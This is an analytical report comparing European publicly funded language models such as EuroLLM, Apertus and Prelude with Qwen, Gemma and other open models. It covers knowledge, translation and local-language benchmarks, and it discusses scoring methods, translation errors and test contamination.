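| EuroLLM-22B | Fully open | 84.1 | 65.6 | 46.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | Fully open | 71.0 | 54.0 | 30.4 | 61.4 | 50.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Fully open | 79.6 | 61.7 | 37.8 | 73.6 | 68.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Fully open | 79.8 | 68.2 | 58.9 | 88.8 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-weight | 69.0 | 54.3 | 35.6 | 75.6 | 37.7 |
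| Gemma-3-12B | Open-weight | 87.9 | 70.3 | 54.9 | 87.5 | 74.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Open-weight | 90.8 | 75.8 | 61.6 | 89.9 | 76.4 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | Open-weight | 90.0 | 76.0 | 65.6 | 90.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Open-weight | 93.1 | 80.6 | 73.1 | 91.4 | 79.3 |

EuroLLM-22B has about a third as many parameters as Apertus 70B but beat it on every test except HellaSwag. The smaller EuroLLM beat Llama-3.1-8B on everything except mathematics. But Gemma-3-12B, with about half as many parameters as EuroLLM-22B, outscored it on all five tests.

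Mistral's model scored in the same range as the non-European models. It was within a point of Gemma-3-27B on MMMLU, ARC and MGSM, beat it by 4 points on MMLU-ProX, and had the highest HellaSwag score of any model tested. A European developer can evidently match Google on these tests, but no publicly funded team had done so.

EuroLLM-22B falls further behind Qwen3-30B-A3B as the questions get harder, trailing by 9 points on ARC, 15 on MMMLU and 26 on MMLU-ProX. Lucky guesses hide part of the gap on the easier tests. Rescaling the scores so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect score earns 100 gives gaps of 12, 20 and 29 points, which still grow with difficulty.

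The pattern looks less dramatic when measured by mistakes, because Qwen made roughly half as many as EuroLLM on each of these three tests. An easy test leaves less room for a large gap. The absolute difference still matters to someone choosing a model, since Qwen would answer about 26 more out of every 100 MMLU-ProX questions correctly.

EuroLLM-22B led OLMo, the fully open American model, by 4 points on ARC but trailed it by 3 on MMMLU, 11 on MGSM and 12 on MMLU-ProX. OLMo is weaker in European languages but better at reasoning through problems, which matters more on the harder tests.

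### The gap in English is just as wide

Comparing a model's MMLU scores in English and in translation distinguishes weak language skills from missing knowledge. A model with poor Danish or Italian should lose many points in translation, while one that lacks the knowledge should score badly in both. The EuroLLM developers' results include both scores.

| Model | MMLU in English | MMMLU in EU languages | Points lost |
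|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.8 | 65.6 | 4.2 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 67.9 | 61.7 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 77.3 | 76.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.4 | 75.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.0 | 80.6 | 4.4 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 80.1 | 68.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 | 54.3 | 14.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 69.3 | 49.3 | 20.0 |

Training on many European languages helps. EuroLLM-9B scored lower than OLMo-3-7B in English (65.5 against 69.3), but beat it by 12 points in the EU languages. This is a strong argument for choosing EuroLLM over English-focused models, though they are not the only alternatives.

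But Qwen and Gemma lost about as few points as EuroLLM-22B, and Mistral lost fewer. EuroLLM trailed Qwen by 15.2 points in English and 15.0 in the EU languages. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the gaps were 25.9 and 26.3 points. EuroLLM performs fairly evenly across the tested languages, but so do its strongest rivals, which answer more questions correctly in every language the average covers.

This result may not extend to smaller languages, because the tests mostly leave out those with the least text online. Foreign developers would have the least reason to work on these languages, so EuroLLM could have an advantage in them. EuroLLM also compares much better with the same rivals on translation, where knowledge matters less.

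### Apertus 1.5 and the models of 2026

The competing models in the EuroLLM comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 against newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. They used Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages from around the world, so the averages in the table include non-European languages. All the models ran without reasoning.

| Model | Global-MMLU, base model | Global-MMLU, instruction-tuned | English MMLU, instruction-tuned |
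|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 54.4 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 56.0 | 59.4 | 70.5 |
| EuroLLM-9B | not given | 55.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.1 | 74.6 | 83.7 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 56.3 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 59.3 | 66.5 | 76.5 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 54.9 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| OLMo 32B | 49.1 | 65.0 | 80.1 |
| K2-V2 70B | 56.1 | 77.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not given | 77.7 | 87.6 |
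| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.6 | 83.0 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | not given | 84.7 | 90.5 |

Apertus improved by about 4 points at both sizes but remains far behind. The 70B model scores 18 points below Gemma 4, despite having more than twice as many parameters, and 8 points below Qwen3.5-9B. Llama 3.3, a model of the same size from December 2024, scores 11 points higher. Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen3.8, so the gap to the newest models could be wider.

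Apertus looks even weaker in English-language mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of secondary-school and early university problems, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 64.0 and Gemma 4 scored 96.4. The update also helped a lot here, up from 34.4 for Apertus 1.0.

Apertus 1.5 is much better at following instructions. On Multi-IF, which tests this over several turns and in several languages, the 8B model scored 83.7, compared with 80.0 for Qwen3.5-9B and 56.4 for EuroLLM-9B. This skill matters more than knowledge of university chemistry when an assistant has to write three bullet points in Italian without using a certain word.

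In the table, Qwen3.5-9B's lead grows slightly, from 13.2 points on English MMLU to 15.2 on Global-MMLU, the closest multilingual counterpart. Xu and colleagues describe the multilingual results more favourably, writing that the lead shrinks from 13 points on English knowledge tests to "two or three points" on multilingual and cultural ones.

Their figure seems to describe Qwen's lead on a typical test rather than its average lead. Across the 12 multilingual and cultural tests they list for the smaller models, Qwen's median lead is just under 3 points and its mean lead is about 6. Apertus is close to Qwen on many of the tests that measure something other than knowledge, such as recognising whether one sentence follows from another, but Qwen still leads by a wide margin on a translated test of general knowledge.

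### Each team ranks its own model first

The two European teams each got better results for their own model. In the EuroLLM developers' tests, EuroLLM-22B beat Apertus 1.0 70B on English MMLU, GSM8K, MMMLU and MGSM. In the Apertus team's tests, Apertus 1.0 70B won on English MMLU, GSM8K, Global-MMLU and MGSM.

| Test | EuroLLM-22B, EuroLLM team | Apertus 1.0 70B, EuroLLM team | EuroLLM-22B, Apertus team | Apertus 1.0 70B, Apertus team |
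|---|---|---|---|---|
| English MMLU | 69.8 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K | 85.5 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| Translated MMLU | 65.6 | 61.7 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| MGSM | 77.8 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 62.2 |

The choice of languages probably explains much of the disagreement between results on the translated tests. The EuroLLM team excluded languages that its model does not support. Global-MMLU and the full MGSM include languages such as Swahili, which Apertus was designed to cover and EuroLLM was not. The EuroLLM team's selection is more relevant to a European office, but it gives EuroLLM an advantage over models trained on more languages.

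EuroLLM-22B's score on GSM8K differs by 14 points between the EuroLLM developers' evaluation and the one by Xu and colleagues. Language can't explain the difference, because GSM8K is in English. The developers used models to judge the answers, while Xu and colleagues used a standard evaluation program. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings of such programs can understate the performance of instruction-tuned models, for example by cutting answers short.

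The scoring method makes an even bigger difference on ARC. The EuroLLM developers had the judges mark written answers, while Xu and colleagues scored the multilingual version by the probability that a model gave each option, adjusted for length. Llama 3.3 70B scored 91.1 with the first method and 46.0 with the second, though the two evaluations also covered different languages.

Probability scoring reduces the differences between instruction-tuned models. Gemma 4 31B and Apertus 1.0 70B tied at 39.5 on multilingual ARC, although Gemma scored 96.8 and Apertus 79.7 on the English version. Apertus 1.5 8B's lead over Qwen3.5-9B on multilingual ARC (42.2 to 39.2) is therefore weak evidence that it would answer more science questions correctly in a conversation.

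Differences of a few points between Apertus and EuroLLM depend on such choices, so neither team's ranking establishes which model is better. The gaps to Qwen and Gemma are more reliable because the two teams found them using different questions, languages and marking methods, even though both had an interest in finding smaller gaps.

### Base models and Prelude

Base-model scores help show where a team falls behind. Among the fully open base models that Xu and colleagues tested, Apertus 1.5 70B had the highest Global-MMLU score (59.3). It scored about 3 points higher than K2-V2, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, and 10 points higher than OLMo.

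Instruction training reversed that order. K2-V2's score rose by 22 points and OLMo's by 16, while Apertus 1.5 70B gained 7 and EuroLLM-22B only 3. These gains are approximate because testers prompt base models differently from chat models. K2-V2's results are erratic (it scored only 31.1 on IFEval, the English instruction-following test), perhaps because the setup did not suit it. Still, these results suggest European teams could catch up with other fully open models by improving their instruction training, which takes far less computing than training a new base model.

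The base version of Qwen3.5-27B scored 19 points higher than Apertus 1.5 70B on Global-MMLU. Between the two families' smaller models, the gap was 21 points for the base versions, and instruction training narrowed it to 15.

Qwen's advantage nearly disappears on tests that need less knowledge. Xu and colleagues also gave the base models six multilingual tests that include choosing the likelier cause of an event, predicting the last word of a passage and picking a sensible ending. Apertus 1.5 8B averaged 49.5 and Qwen3.5-9B 48.3, while Apertus 1.5 70B averaged 52.3 and Qwen3.5-27B 53.6. The Apertus base models seem to handle the languages about as well as Qwen but know less. (They did slightly worse on these tests than Apertus 1.0, so the update cost them a little.)

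OpenEuroLLM's new Prelude 9B fits the same pattern. OpenEuroLLM reports that the model consistently ranks among the strongest open models on multilingual tests including Global-MMLU, translated HellaSwag and Belebele. *TildeOpen-30b* explains that Belebele's questions are about short passages and have four possible answers each. A model can therefore do well by understanding the passage. Another of the tests, MultiBLiMP, checks whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

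Prelude and Qwen3.5-9B have about the same average in the consortium's multilingual comparison. But the consortium chose the rival models and the tests, as GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) points out. An average that includes grammar and reading comprehension can also hide a gap in knowledge, as the Apertus results show.

The German results are clearer because the consortium tested German in more depth. In OpenEuroLLM's German charts, Prelude scored higher than all the other fully open models in the comparison, including Apertus 8B, a 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM and OLMo 3 7B. It also beat Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3.5-9B was noticeably better on average, though Prelude matched or beat it on a few tests, such as answering questions in a conversation about a text.

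These results apply only to the base model. Experience with Apertus and EuroLLM suggests that the quality of the instruction-tuned version will depend heavily on that last stage of training.

### What reasoning mode would change

Switching reasoning off probably reduces Qwen's lead, since EuroLLM-22B has no reasoning mode and is unaffected. This restriction is fairly mild because the EuroLLM developers let every model write long answers, so Qwen could still work through problems in its reply.

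Reasoning raises scores more in maths than on tests of general knowledge. With reasoning on, Apertus 1.5 8B rose from 51.2 to 71.4 on MATH-500 but only from 70.5 to 74.5 on English MMLU. The instruction-tuned OLMo 32B scored 79.6 on MATH-500 and its separate reasoning version scored 88.2, but the two differed by less than 3 points on MMLU. Longer reasoning can help a model solve an equation, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as the year of a treaty.

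The benefit of reasoning carries over at least partly to other languages. Xu and colleagues report that reasoning added 8 points on Global-MMLU. That would bring Apertus 1.5 8B to about 67, well below the 74.6 that Qwen3.5-9B scored without reasoning. On MGSM, reasoning raised the 8B model's score by about 2 points and lowered the 70B model's by almost 2.

A model can have a reasoning mode and still be poor at reasoning. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, Apertus 1.5 70B answered 27.9% correctly with reasoning on, while OLMo's 32B reasoning model, which is also fully open and has published data, answered 80.0% correctly. Comparisons without reasoning therefore don't show that European public models are well behind in this area.

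Comparing models with reasoning off can still make sense, because a clerk who wants a letter summarised may not want to wait. The EuroLLM developers' comparison is fair for quick answers but less useful for a user who needs the best solution to a hard problem.

### Translation errors and American questions

HellaSwag is especially vulnerable to translation errors. If a program translates a passage and its possible endings separately, the correct ending may no longer fit the passage grammatically. In Polish, for example, past-tense verbs must match the gender of their subject, so an ending translated on its own may have the wrong verb form. A model could then reject the correct ending because of the grammatical error.

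These translation errors lower every model's scores, and they affect comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models. Low Hungarian scores may be due to bad translations or to models being bad at Hungarian. Qwen and EuroLLM answer the same faulty Hungarian questions, so translation errors alone are unlikely to produce a 15-point gap between them. The errors could matter for the small differences between Apertus and EuroLLM.

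The choice of translator could also favour one model. For earlier tests of the 9B model, the EuroLLM developers translated MMLU-Pro into six EU languages with the translation model Tower, according to the model card. They also used Tower to translate some of their training documents. Training on Tower's phrasing might make Tower's questions slightly easier for the model. The comparison of the 22B model uses MMLU-ProX, which other researchers translated.

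Even a flawless translation of MMLU would contain questions about the United States. About a tenth of its questions concern professional law, mostly in the style of the US bar exam, and other sections cover American history and foreign policy. A model can answer these correctly in Portuguese without knowing anything about Portuguese tenancy law. The reverse is also possible, so a European model's knowledge of its own region adds very little to its MMMLU score.

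The American content of translated tests is the best objection to using them to judge European models, but it applies to some tests more than others. Mathematics and physics do not vary by country, so American content cannot explain why EuroLLM-22B trails Gemma-3-27B by 12 points on MGSM, a mathematics test. Only tests written in Europe can show whether the public models know enough about Europe to make up for that gap.

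### Leaked questions and training for the test

Contamination is harder to find in translated tests. A developer who searches the training data for copies of an English question may miss its Czech translation, and a model that has memorised the answer in English may be able to use it in Czech. Contamination could raise the score of any of the models, but outsiders can check for it only in the fully open ones.

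OpenEuroLLM reports Prelude's English results on tests from which it has removed questions that overlap with the training data, but it has not explicitly checked the German tests for overlap, so Prelude's strong German results need more caution. EuroLLM-22B was trained on GSM8K's practice problems, which should help it on MGSM too, since MGSM's questions come from the GSM8K test.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by keeping whichever version scores best. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside six benchmarks that they did not use to choose between versions. After the first stage of instruction training, Apertus 1.5 8B's average rose by 7.7 points on the benchmarks used for selection and by 3.5 on the six set aside. For the 70B model, the gains were 9.0 and 3.2 points.

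Part of that difference may come from the particular tests, since one of the six is GPQA, on which the Apertus models score little better than guessing. But the result suggests that users should expect smaller improvements than the headline scores imply. Alibaba and Google may tune their models to public tests as much or more, and have not given outsiders a similar way to check. Leaks and tuning could therefore explain some of Qwen's lead, though nobody has shown that they explain most of it.

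### Size, openness and the developers' replies

Taking size into account does not make the European models look much better. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs more memory than EuroLLM-22B but less computing to run. Qwen3-14B needs less of both and still beat EuroLLM-22B by 10 points on MMMLU and 21 on MMLU-ProX. The comparison is worst for Apertus 1.0 70B, which scored 9 points below Gemma-3-12B on MMMLU.

The developers prefer to compare their models with other fully open ones. The EuroLLM team called its family the strongest fully open European alternative. That was reasonable given the team's own tests, but Apertus 1.5 has since scored higher in the Apertus team's tests. OLMo and K2-V2, which are fully open models from outside Europe, score higher than EuroLLM and Apertus, so openness alone does not explain the European models' lower scores.

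Both teams accept that the best open-weight models are stronger than their own. The EuroLLM developers say the Apertus base model beats theirs partly because it was trained on much more text, and they expect more good data to narrow the gap. The amount of text is a less convincing explanation for the gap with Qwen, which is also far ahead of Apertus. According to its project page, OpenEuroLLM has started work on a 32-billion-parameter model, which will test whether a larger model trained on European machines can do better.

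A public body that chooses EuroLLM-22B over Qwen3-30B-A3B depends less on foreign models but gets about 15 fewer correct answers per 100 general questions, and the gap is wider on hard questions. EuroLLM-22B's lower MMMLU score does not refute the University of Edinburgh's argument that foreign models may not stay available.

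## Machine translation tests

Europe's publicly funded models come closest to foreign ones on translation. EuroLLM-22B scores far below Qwen3-30B-A3B on general knowledge but above it on all three translation tests in its developers' comparison. It also ties with Google's Gemma-3-27B on two of them. That tie is fairly well supported for edited prose such as news and official documents, but it seems less certain for harder, more informal texts and when people rank the translations.

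### What the tests contain

FLORES-200 is a set of English sentences from sites such as Wikinews and Wikivoyage, with professional translations into about 200 languages. Models translate each sentence on its own. The other two tests come from WMT, an annual conference where teams compete to translate new texts. WMT24++ has translations of the 2024 competition's English texts into 55 languages and dialects, and WMT25 is the test from the 2025 competition.

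The WMT25 organisers made the test hard on purpose, using a program to estimate how difficult each text would be and keeping the hardest news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). They also supplied whole documents, so a model has to keep names, pronouns and tone consistent across paragraphs. The transcripts came from speech recognition software and include its mistakes.

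The "EU average" covers different languages in each test. Only FLORES includes Irish and Maltese. WMT25 has professional reference translations for just three pairs of EU languages: English to Czech, English to Estonian and Czech to German. The EuroLLM developers' scoring method needs a reference, so their WMT25 average probably depends on those three pairs.

### How COMET scores a translation

The developers used COMET-22, a neural network trained to predict the ratings that people gave earlier machine translations. It converts three texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning: the source (*s*), the machine's translation (*t*) and a human reference translation (*r*). It then multiplies and subtracts these lists, entry by entry, to measure how closely the translation agrees with the other two:

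score = *f*(*t*, *r*, *t* × *s*, *t* × *r*, |*t* − *s*|, |*t* − *r*|)

Here *f* is a small network that turns the results into a single number, usually between 0 and 1, which developers multiply by 100. Unlike older metrics, which count matching words or letters, COMET can give a high score to a good translation that is worded differently from the reference.

A COMET score is not a percentage of correct sentences. As a rough guide, when two systems differ by about one point over a large test, people usually prefer the one with the higher score. A difference of one or two tenths predicts their preference hardly better than chance. Someone reading a single translated letter probably wouldn't notice either difference.

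### EuroLLM and its rivals

The table gives the COMET scores for EU languages from *EuroLLM-22B*.

| Model | FLORES-200 | WMT24++ | WMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 88.9 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 88.9 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 87.8 | 81.5 | 80.0 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 85.1 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 86.7 | 79.7 | 70.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 68.0 | 62.4 | 40.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 80.1 | 74.3 | 57.2 |
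| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6 | 75.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.0 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.8 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.6 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.0 | 81.8 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 86.3 | 82.2 | 77.9 |

EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B are effectively tied on FLORES and WMT24++, with scores a tenth of a point apart. Gemma's 3-point lead on WMT25 is meaningful, as are EuroLLM's leads of about 2 to 3 points over Qwen3-30B-A3B on each test.

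EuroLLM-9B does almost as well as the 22B model and beats all three Qwen models on every test. An office that mainly wants translations would gain little from the larger EuroLLM. On MMLU-ProX, the two EuroLLM models are almost 8 points apart.

Apertus 70B scored 5.5 points lower than its 8B version on WMT24++, but it had the highest score of any fully open model on WMT25. If it wrote these languages badly, it should have done poorly on both tests. Perhaps it sometimes mishandled the request, for example by adding comments or replying in the wrong language, but the EuroLLM developers do not explain the low WMT24++ score.

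### Why translation is easier to catch up on

The most likely reason for EuroLLM's strength is its training on parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. Europe has an unusually large amount of this text because the EU publishes so much in many languages. The developers gathered it from 37 public collections, including debates in the European Parliament and documents from the European Central Bank and the European Medicines Agency. Later in training, they added whole translated documents.

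Parallel text, such as the millions of sentence pairs from the European Parliament, teaches a model to express the same content in another language. Translation requires little else, because the source text supplies the content. Parallel text helps little with chemistry questions, which depend on facts that the question leaves out, or with mathematics problems, which require a chain of steps.

Other results suggest that translation and general knowledge are largely separate skills. The new instruction training that improved EuroLLM's general knowledge changed its FLORES and WMT24++ scores by at most 0.1, and OLMo-3.1-32B translates much worse than EuroLLM-22B despite having more general knowledge. However, nobody has trained a EuroLLM without parallel text for comparison, and Gemma translates equally well, although Google has not disclosed how much parallel text it used.

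### Reasons to doubt the tie

EuroLLM's developers kept a sentence pair for training only if CometKiwi-22 rated it at least 0.7. CometKiwi-22 is a version of COMET, the metric they later used for testing, that needs no reference translation. EuroLLM may therefore have learned to write translations that COMET rates highly, whether or not people prefer them.

Automatic metrics can rank a system higher than human raters do. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system based on a Chinese model, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tower, from the EuroLLM partner Unbabel, led every automatic ranking that year but not all the human ones. Metrics are especially likely to overrate systems that produce many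 translations and use a metric to pick the best. EuroLLM-22B produced only one translation of each text, so the effect on its scores is probably smaller.

EuroLLM may also have an advantage on FLORES because its training included similar sentences. Martins and colleagues used the FLORES development set and the 2021 and 2022 WMT tests in the 9B model's original instruction training, and reserved WMT tests from 2023 onwards for evaluation. The FLORES development sentences are separate from the test sentences but come from the same collection. EuroLLM-22B does worst against Gemma on the newest test, as one would expect if familiarity helped it on FLORES, although that test is also harder and uses longer texts.

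COMET is also least reliable in the smallest languages. COMET-22 is built on a multilingual model that was not trained on Maltese, so its Maltese scores are not very trustworthy. The WMT25 organisers stopped using learned metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had shown that they work for those languages. This makes it hard to check whether EuroLLM has an advantage in small languages.

### Newer rivals and a simpler metric

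Xu and colleagues, who developed Apertus, tested EuroLLM-22B against Google's newer Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. They used chrF, which counts the short runs of letters that a translation shares with a reference translation. A good translation can score lower because its wording differs from the reference, but chrF has no learned biases and works in any language with a reference. The table gives the scores for news texts. The first column is the average for translation from English into 21 of the EU's official languages. The last column is for translation from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh.

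| Model | 21 EU languages | German | Estonian | Latvian | Sursilvan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 61.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 59.0 | 31.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 60.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.9 | 60.9 | 49.3 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.8 | 58.7 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 54.2 | 56.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 | 32.7 |

EuroLLM-22B slightly outscored Gemma 4, a newer and larger Google model, in a test run by a rival team. Its lead came mostly from the Baltic languages. Gemma 4's Estonian score is suspiciously low, since an older and smaller Gemma did better, but the two models' averages are still almost equal without Estonian (61.8 and 61.5). Gemma 4 scored slightly higher in several languages, including Dutch, Swedish and Greek.

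Apertus 1.5 8B also did well for its size, scoring within a point of Gemma 4. Ministral was almost 6 points behind Apertus and did especially badly in the Baltic languages. Mistral's general strength evidently does not extend to translation at this size.

### Sentences and documents

Testing sentences in isolation can hide mistakes, such as the wrong pronoun for someone introduced two sentences earlier. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes how researchers had claimed that machines translated as well as people, based on ratings by inexperienced raters who judged sentences out of context.

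EuroLLM's lower score on WMT25 could therefore reflect a weakness with whole documents, but results on Swiss government texts suggest otherwise. Xu and colleagues had models translate these documents between English, French, German and Italian and scored the results with CometKiwi. EuroLLM-22B and Gemma 4 scored within 0.3 points of each other on all 12 language pairs. But official prose is close to much of EuroLLM's parallel text, so this is an easy test for it.

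The type of text may matter more than its length. On the news part of WMT25, EuroLLM-22B beat Gemma 3 12B by about 3 to 5 chrF points in each of the three EU pairs, but when the EuroLLM developers ran WMT25, Gemma 3 12B led by 1.5 COMET points. The two teams used different metrics, so their results are only roughly comparable, but one plausible explanation is that EuroLLM is good at news and weaker at fiction, social media posts and garbled transcripts. This would matter little to a ministry translating regulations, but a company translating customer complaints would benefit from testing the models on its own messages.

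### Romansh and Swiss German

The publicly funded Apertus has its clearest advantage in Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers and several written varieties. The developers gave Apertus 1.5 special training in translating into these varieties, and the 8B model's score for one of them, Sursilvan, rose from 51.4 to 62.2, nearly 17 points higher than Gemma 4's. Gains were similar or larger in several other varieties.

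Bilingual raters agreed when Xu and colleagues asked them to score four models' translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced each one. In Sursilvan, Apertus 1.5 8B averaged 77.1, up from 51.8 for the previous version, while EuroLLM averaged 3.5 and Ministral 0. Apertus 1.5 did poorly in Swiss German, scoring 34.2 in Bernese German and 28.3 in the dialect of St. Gallen, though it still scored higher than EuroLLM and Ministral.

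After the update, Apertus's chrF score for Serbian in Cyrillic fell from 54.9 to 8.2, probably because the new version writes Serbian in the Latin alphabet. Serbian readers could still understand the output, but chrF compares characters, and almost none of the letters would match a Cyrillic reference translation.

The developers suggest that the 8B model is better suited to translation than the 70B, based partly on a set of 911 very difficult texts. The 8B model scored 1.32% on these (12 texts) and the 70B scored 0.66% (6 texts), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

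### What human raters preferred

In the same blind test, EuroLLM-22B was rated highest in six of the eight language pairs that did not involve Swiss varieties. It averaged 85.8, compared with 82.9 for Apertus 1.5 8B and 73.1 for Ministral. The raters came from the Apertus team and its professional contacts, so a result favouring EuroLLM is fairly credible. But they did not rate Gemma or Qwen, so the test cannot confirm the tie with foreign models.

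Small differences in automatic scores can also be a poor guide to human ratings. In Dutch, Apertus 1.5 trailed EuroLLM by 0.7 chrF points, and raters scored it 11 points lower. In Russian, it trailed by 0.6 chrF points, but raters scored it 10 points higher.

WMT25 offers the best human evaluation of EuroLLM against foreign models, and EuroLLM does less well in it. For English to Estonian, people rated 19 entries, including a human translation. The EuroLLM-22B preview finished between 13th and 17th, its best result in any language pair. Ranks are ranges because some systems were too close to separate. The team Yolu finished 7th or 8th with a version of Qwen3-14B that it had trained further for translation. For English to Italian, EuroLLM-9B finished between 14th and 16th, and a system built on Gemma 3 27B finished between 1st and 4th.

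Part of the difference comes from preparation, since Yolu and the Gemma team tuned their systems for translation while the organisers ran EuroLLM as it was. The organisers used the same prompt for every general model and acknowledge that this may have hurt EuroLLM, which expects particular instructions. The preview also could not process the longest documents at once, but the final version can. EuroLLM itself was also at fault, as the organisers found that the 9B model often copied large parts of the English text instead of translating them.

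Specialised training did not close the gap either. Six teams built their entries on EuroLLM and seven on Qwen. In Estonian, the best EuroLLM-based entry finished between 12th and 15th, behind Yolu. So a skilled team can adapt a Chinese model to translate into a small EU language better than a model designed for the EU's languages.

The organisers designed the 2026 competition to be a fairer test for such models. In Kocmi's announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (2026), they promised that people would rate every system, with none excluded on the basis of automatic metrics, and that the tests of general language models would focus on open-weight ones.

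## Tests written in the local language and national leaderboards

Tests written in the local language can measure knowledge that translated American tests leave out, such as Portuguese tenancy law. European models do slightly better against foreign models on these tests than on translated ones, but Qwen and Gemma still score higher, even on questions about Switzerland.

### Local exams and cultural quizzes

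INCLUDE consists of multiple-choice questions from real exams in 44 languages, about a third of which are official EU languages. A question in Greek may be about Greek history, but others cover subjects such as biology that are much the same everywhere. MultiLoKo covers 31 languages and requires short written answers to questions that people wrote about topics that matter locally. It also includes translations of questions into and out of English, so researchers can compare local questions with imported ones.

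Xu and colleagues ran INCLUDE and three cultural quizzes on Apertus 1.5 and competing models, with reasoning turned off. BLEnD covers everyday matters such as food and holidays in 16 countries and regions, CulturalBench covers customs around the world, and SwitzerlandQA covers Switzerland. The table also includes Global-MMLU, the translated knowledge test, for comparison.

| Model | Global-MMLU (translated) | INCLUDE-44 | BLEnD | CulturalBench | SwitzerlandQA |
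|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 59.4 | 56.9 | 67.3 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 55.0 | 51.5 | 66.5 | 46.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 53.2 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.6 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 66.5 | 61.6 | 69.8 | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 58.2 | 55.3 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 66.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.0 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 77.1 | 74.3 |

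The seven smaller models that Xu and colleagues tested rank in the same order on INCLUDE as on the translated test, except that Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 1.0 8B swap places. On a second set of INCLUDE questions, Qwen3.5-9B led Apertus 1.5 8B by 5 points instead of 14, but every model scored much lower on that set, which leaves less room for a large gap.

Local questions may change so little because a model that does well on one kind of test tends to do well on others. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2025), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, found that a single underlying factor explained 95% of the variation in models' results across different Danish tests.

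The two worldwide cultural quizzes are less useful for judging knowledge of Europe. On BLEnD, the four smaller models in the table are within 3 points of each other. On CulturalBench, EuroLLM-9B trails Llama 3.1 8B by more than 20 points, but the test includes questions about customs outside Europe, such as Indonesian weddings, where a European developer has no particular advantage. Scores also depend on how a model handles the questions. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B scored 69.9 on CulturalBench, 9 points more than the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by about as much, so it doesn't explain the gap between Apertus and Qwen.

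### How much being European helps

SwitzerlandQA is the fairest of these tests for measuring a home advantage, at least for the Swiss model Apertus. The next table shows how far Qwen led other models on the translated test, on INCLUDE and on SwitzerlandQA. It includes Llama 3.1 8B as a control because that model is American and should have no home advantage on questions about Switzerland.

| Qwen's lead, in points | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE-44 | SwitzerlandQA |
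|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B over Apertus 1.5 8B | 15.2 | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B over EuroLLM-9B | 19.6 | 19.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B over Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7 | 17.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B over Apertus 1.5 70B | 16.5 | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B over EuroLLM-22B | 24.8 | 21.8 | 8.0 |

Qwen's lead over Apertus 1.5 8B is about 12 points smaller on the Swiss test than on the translated one. Its lead over Llama, a US model, shrinks by 10 points, so most of the narrowing isn't a European home advantage. Qwen may be relatively weak on questions about Switzerland, or the Swiss test may separate models less sharply.

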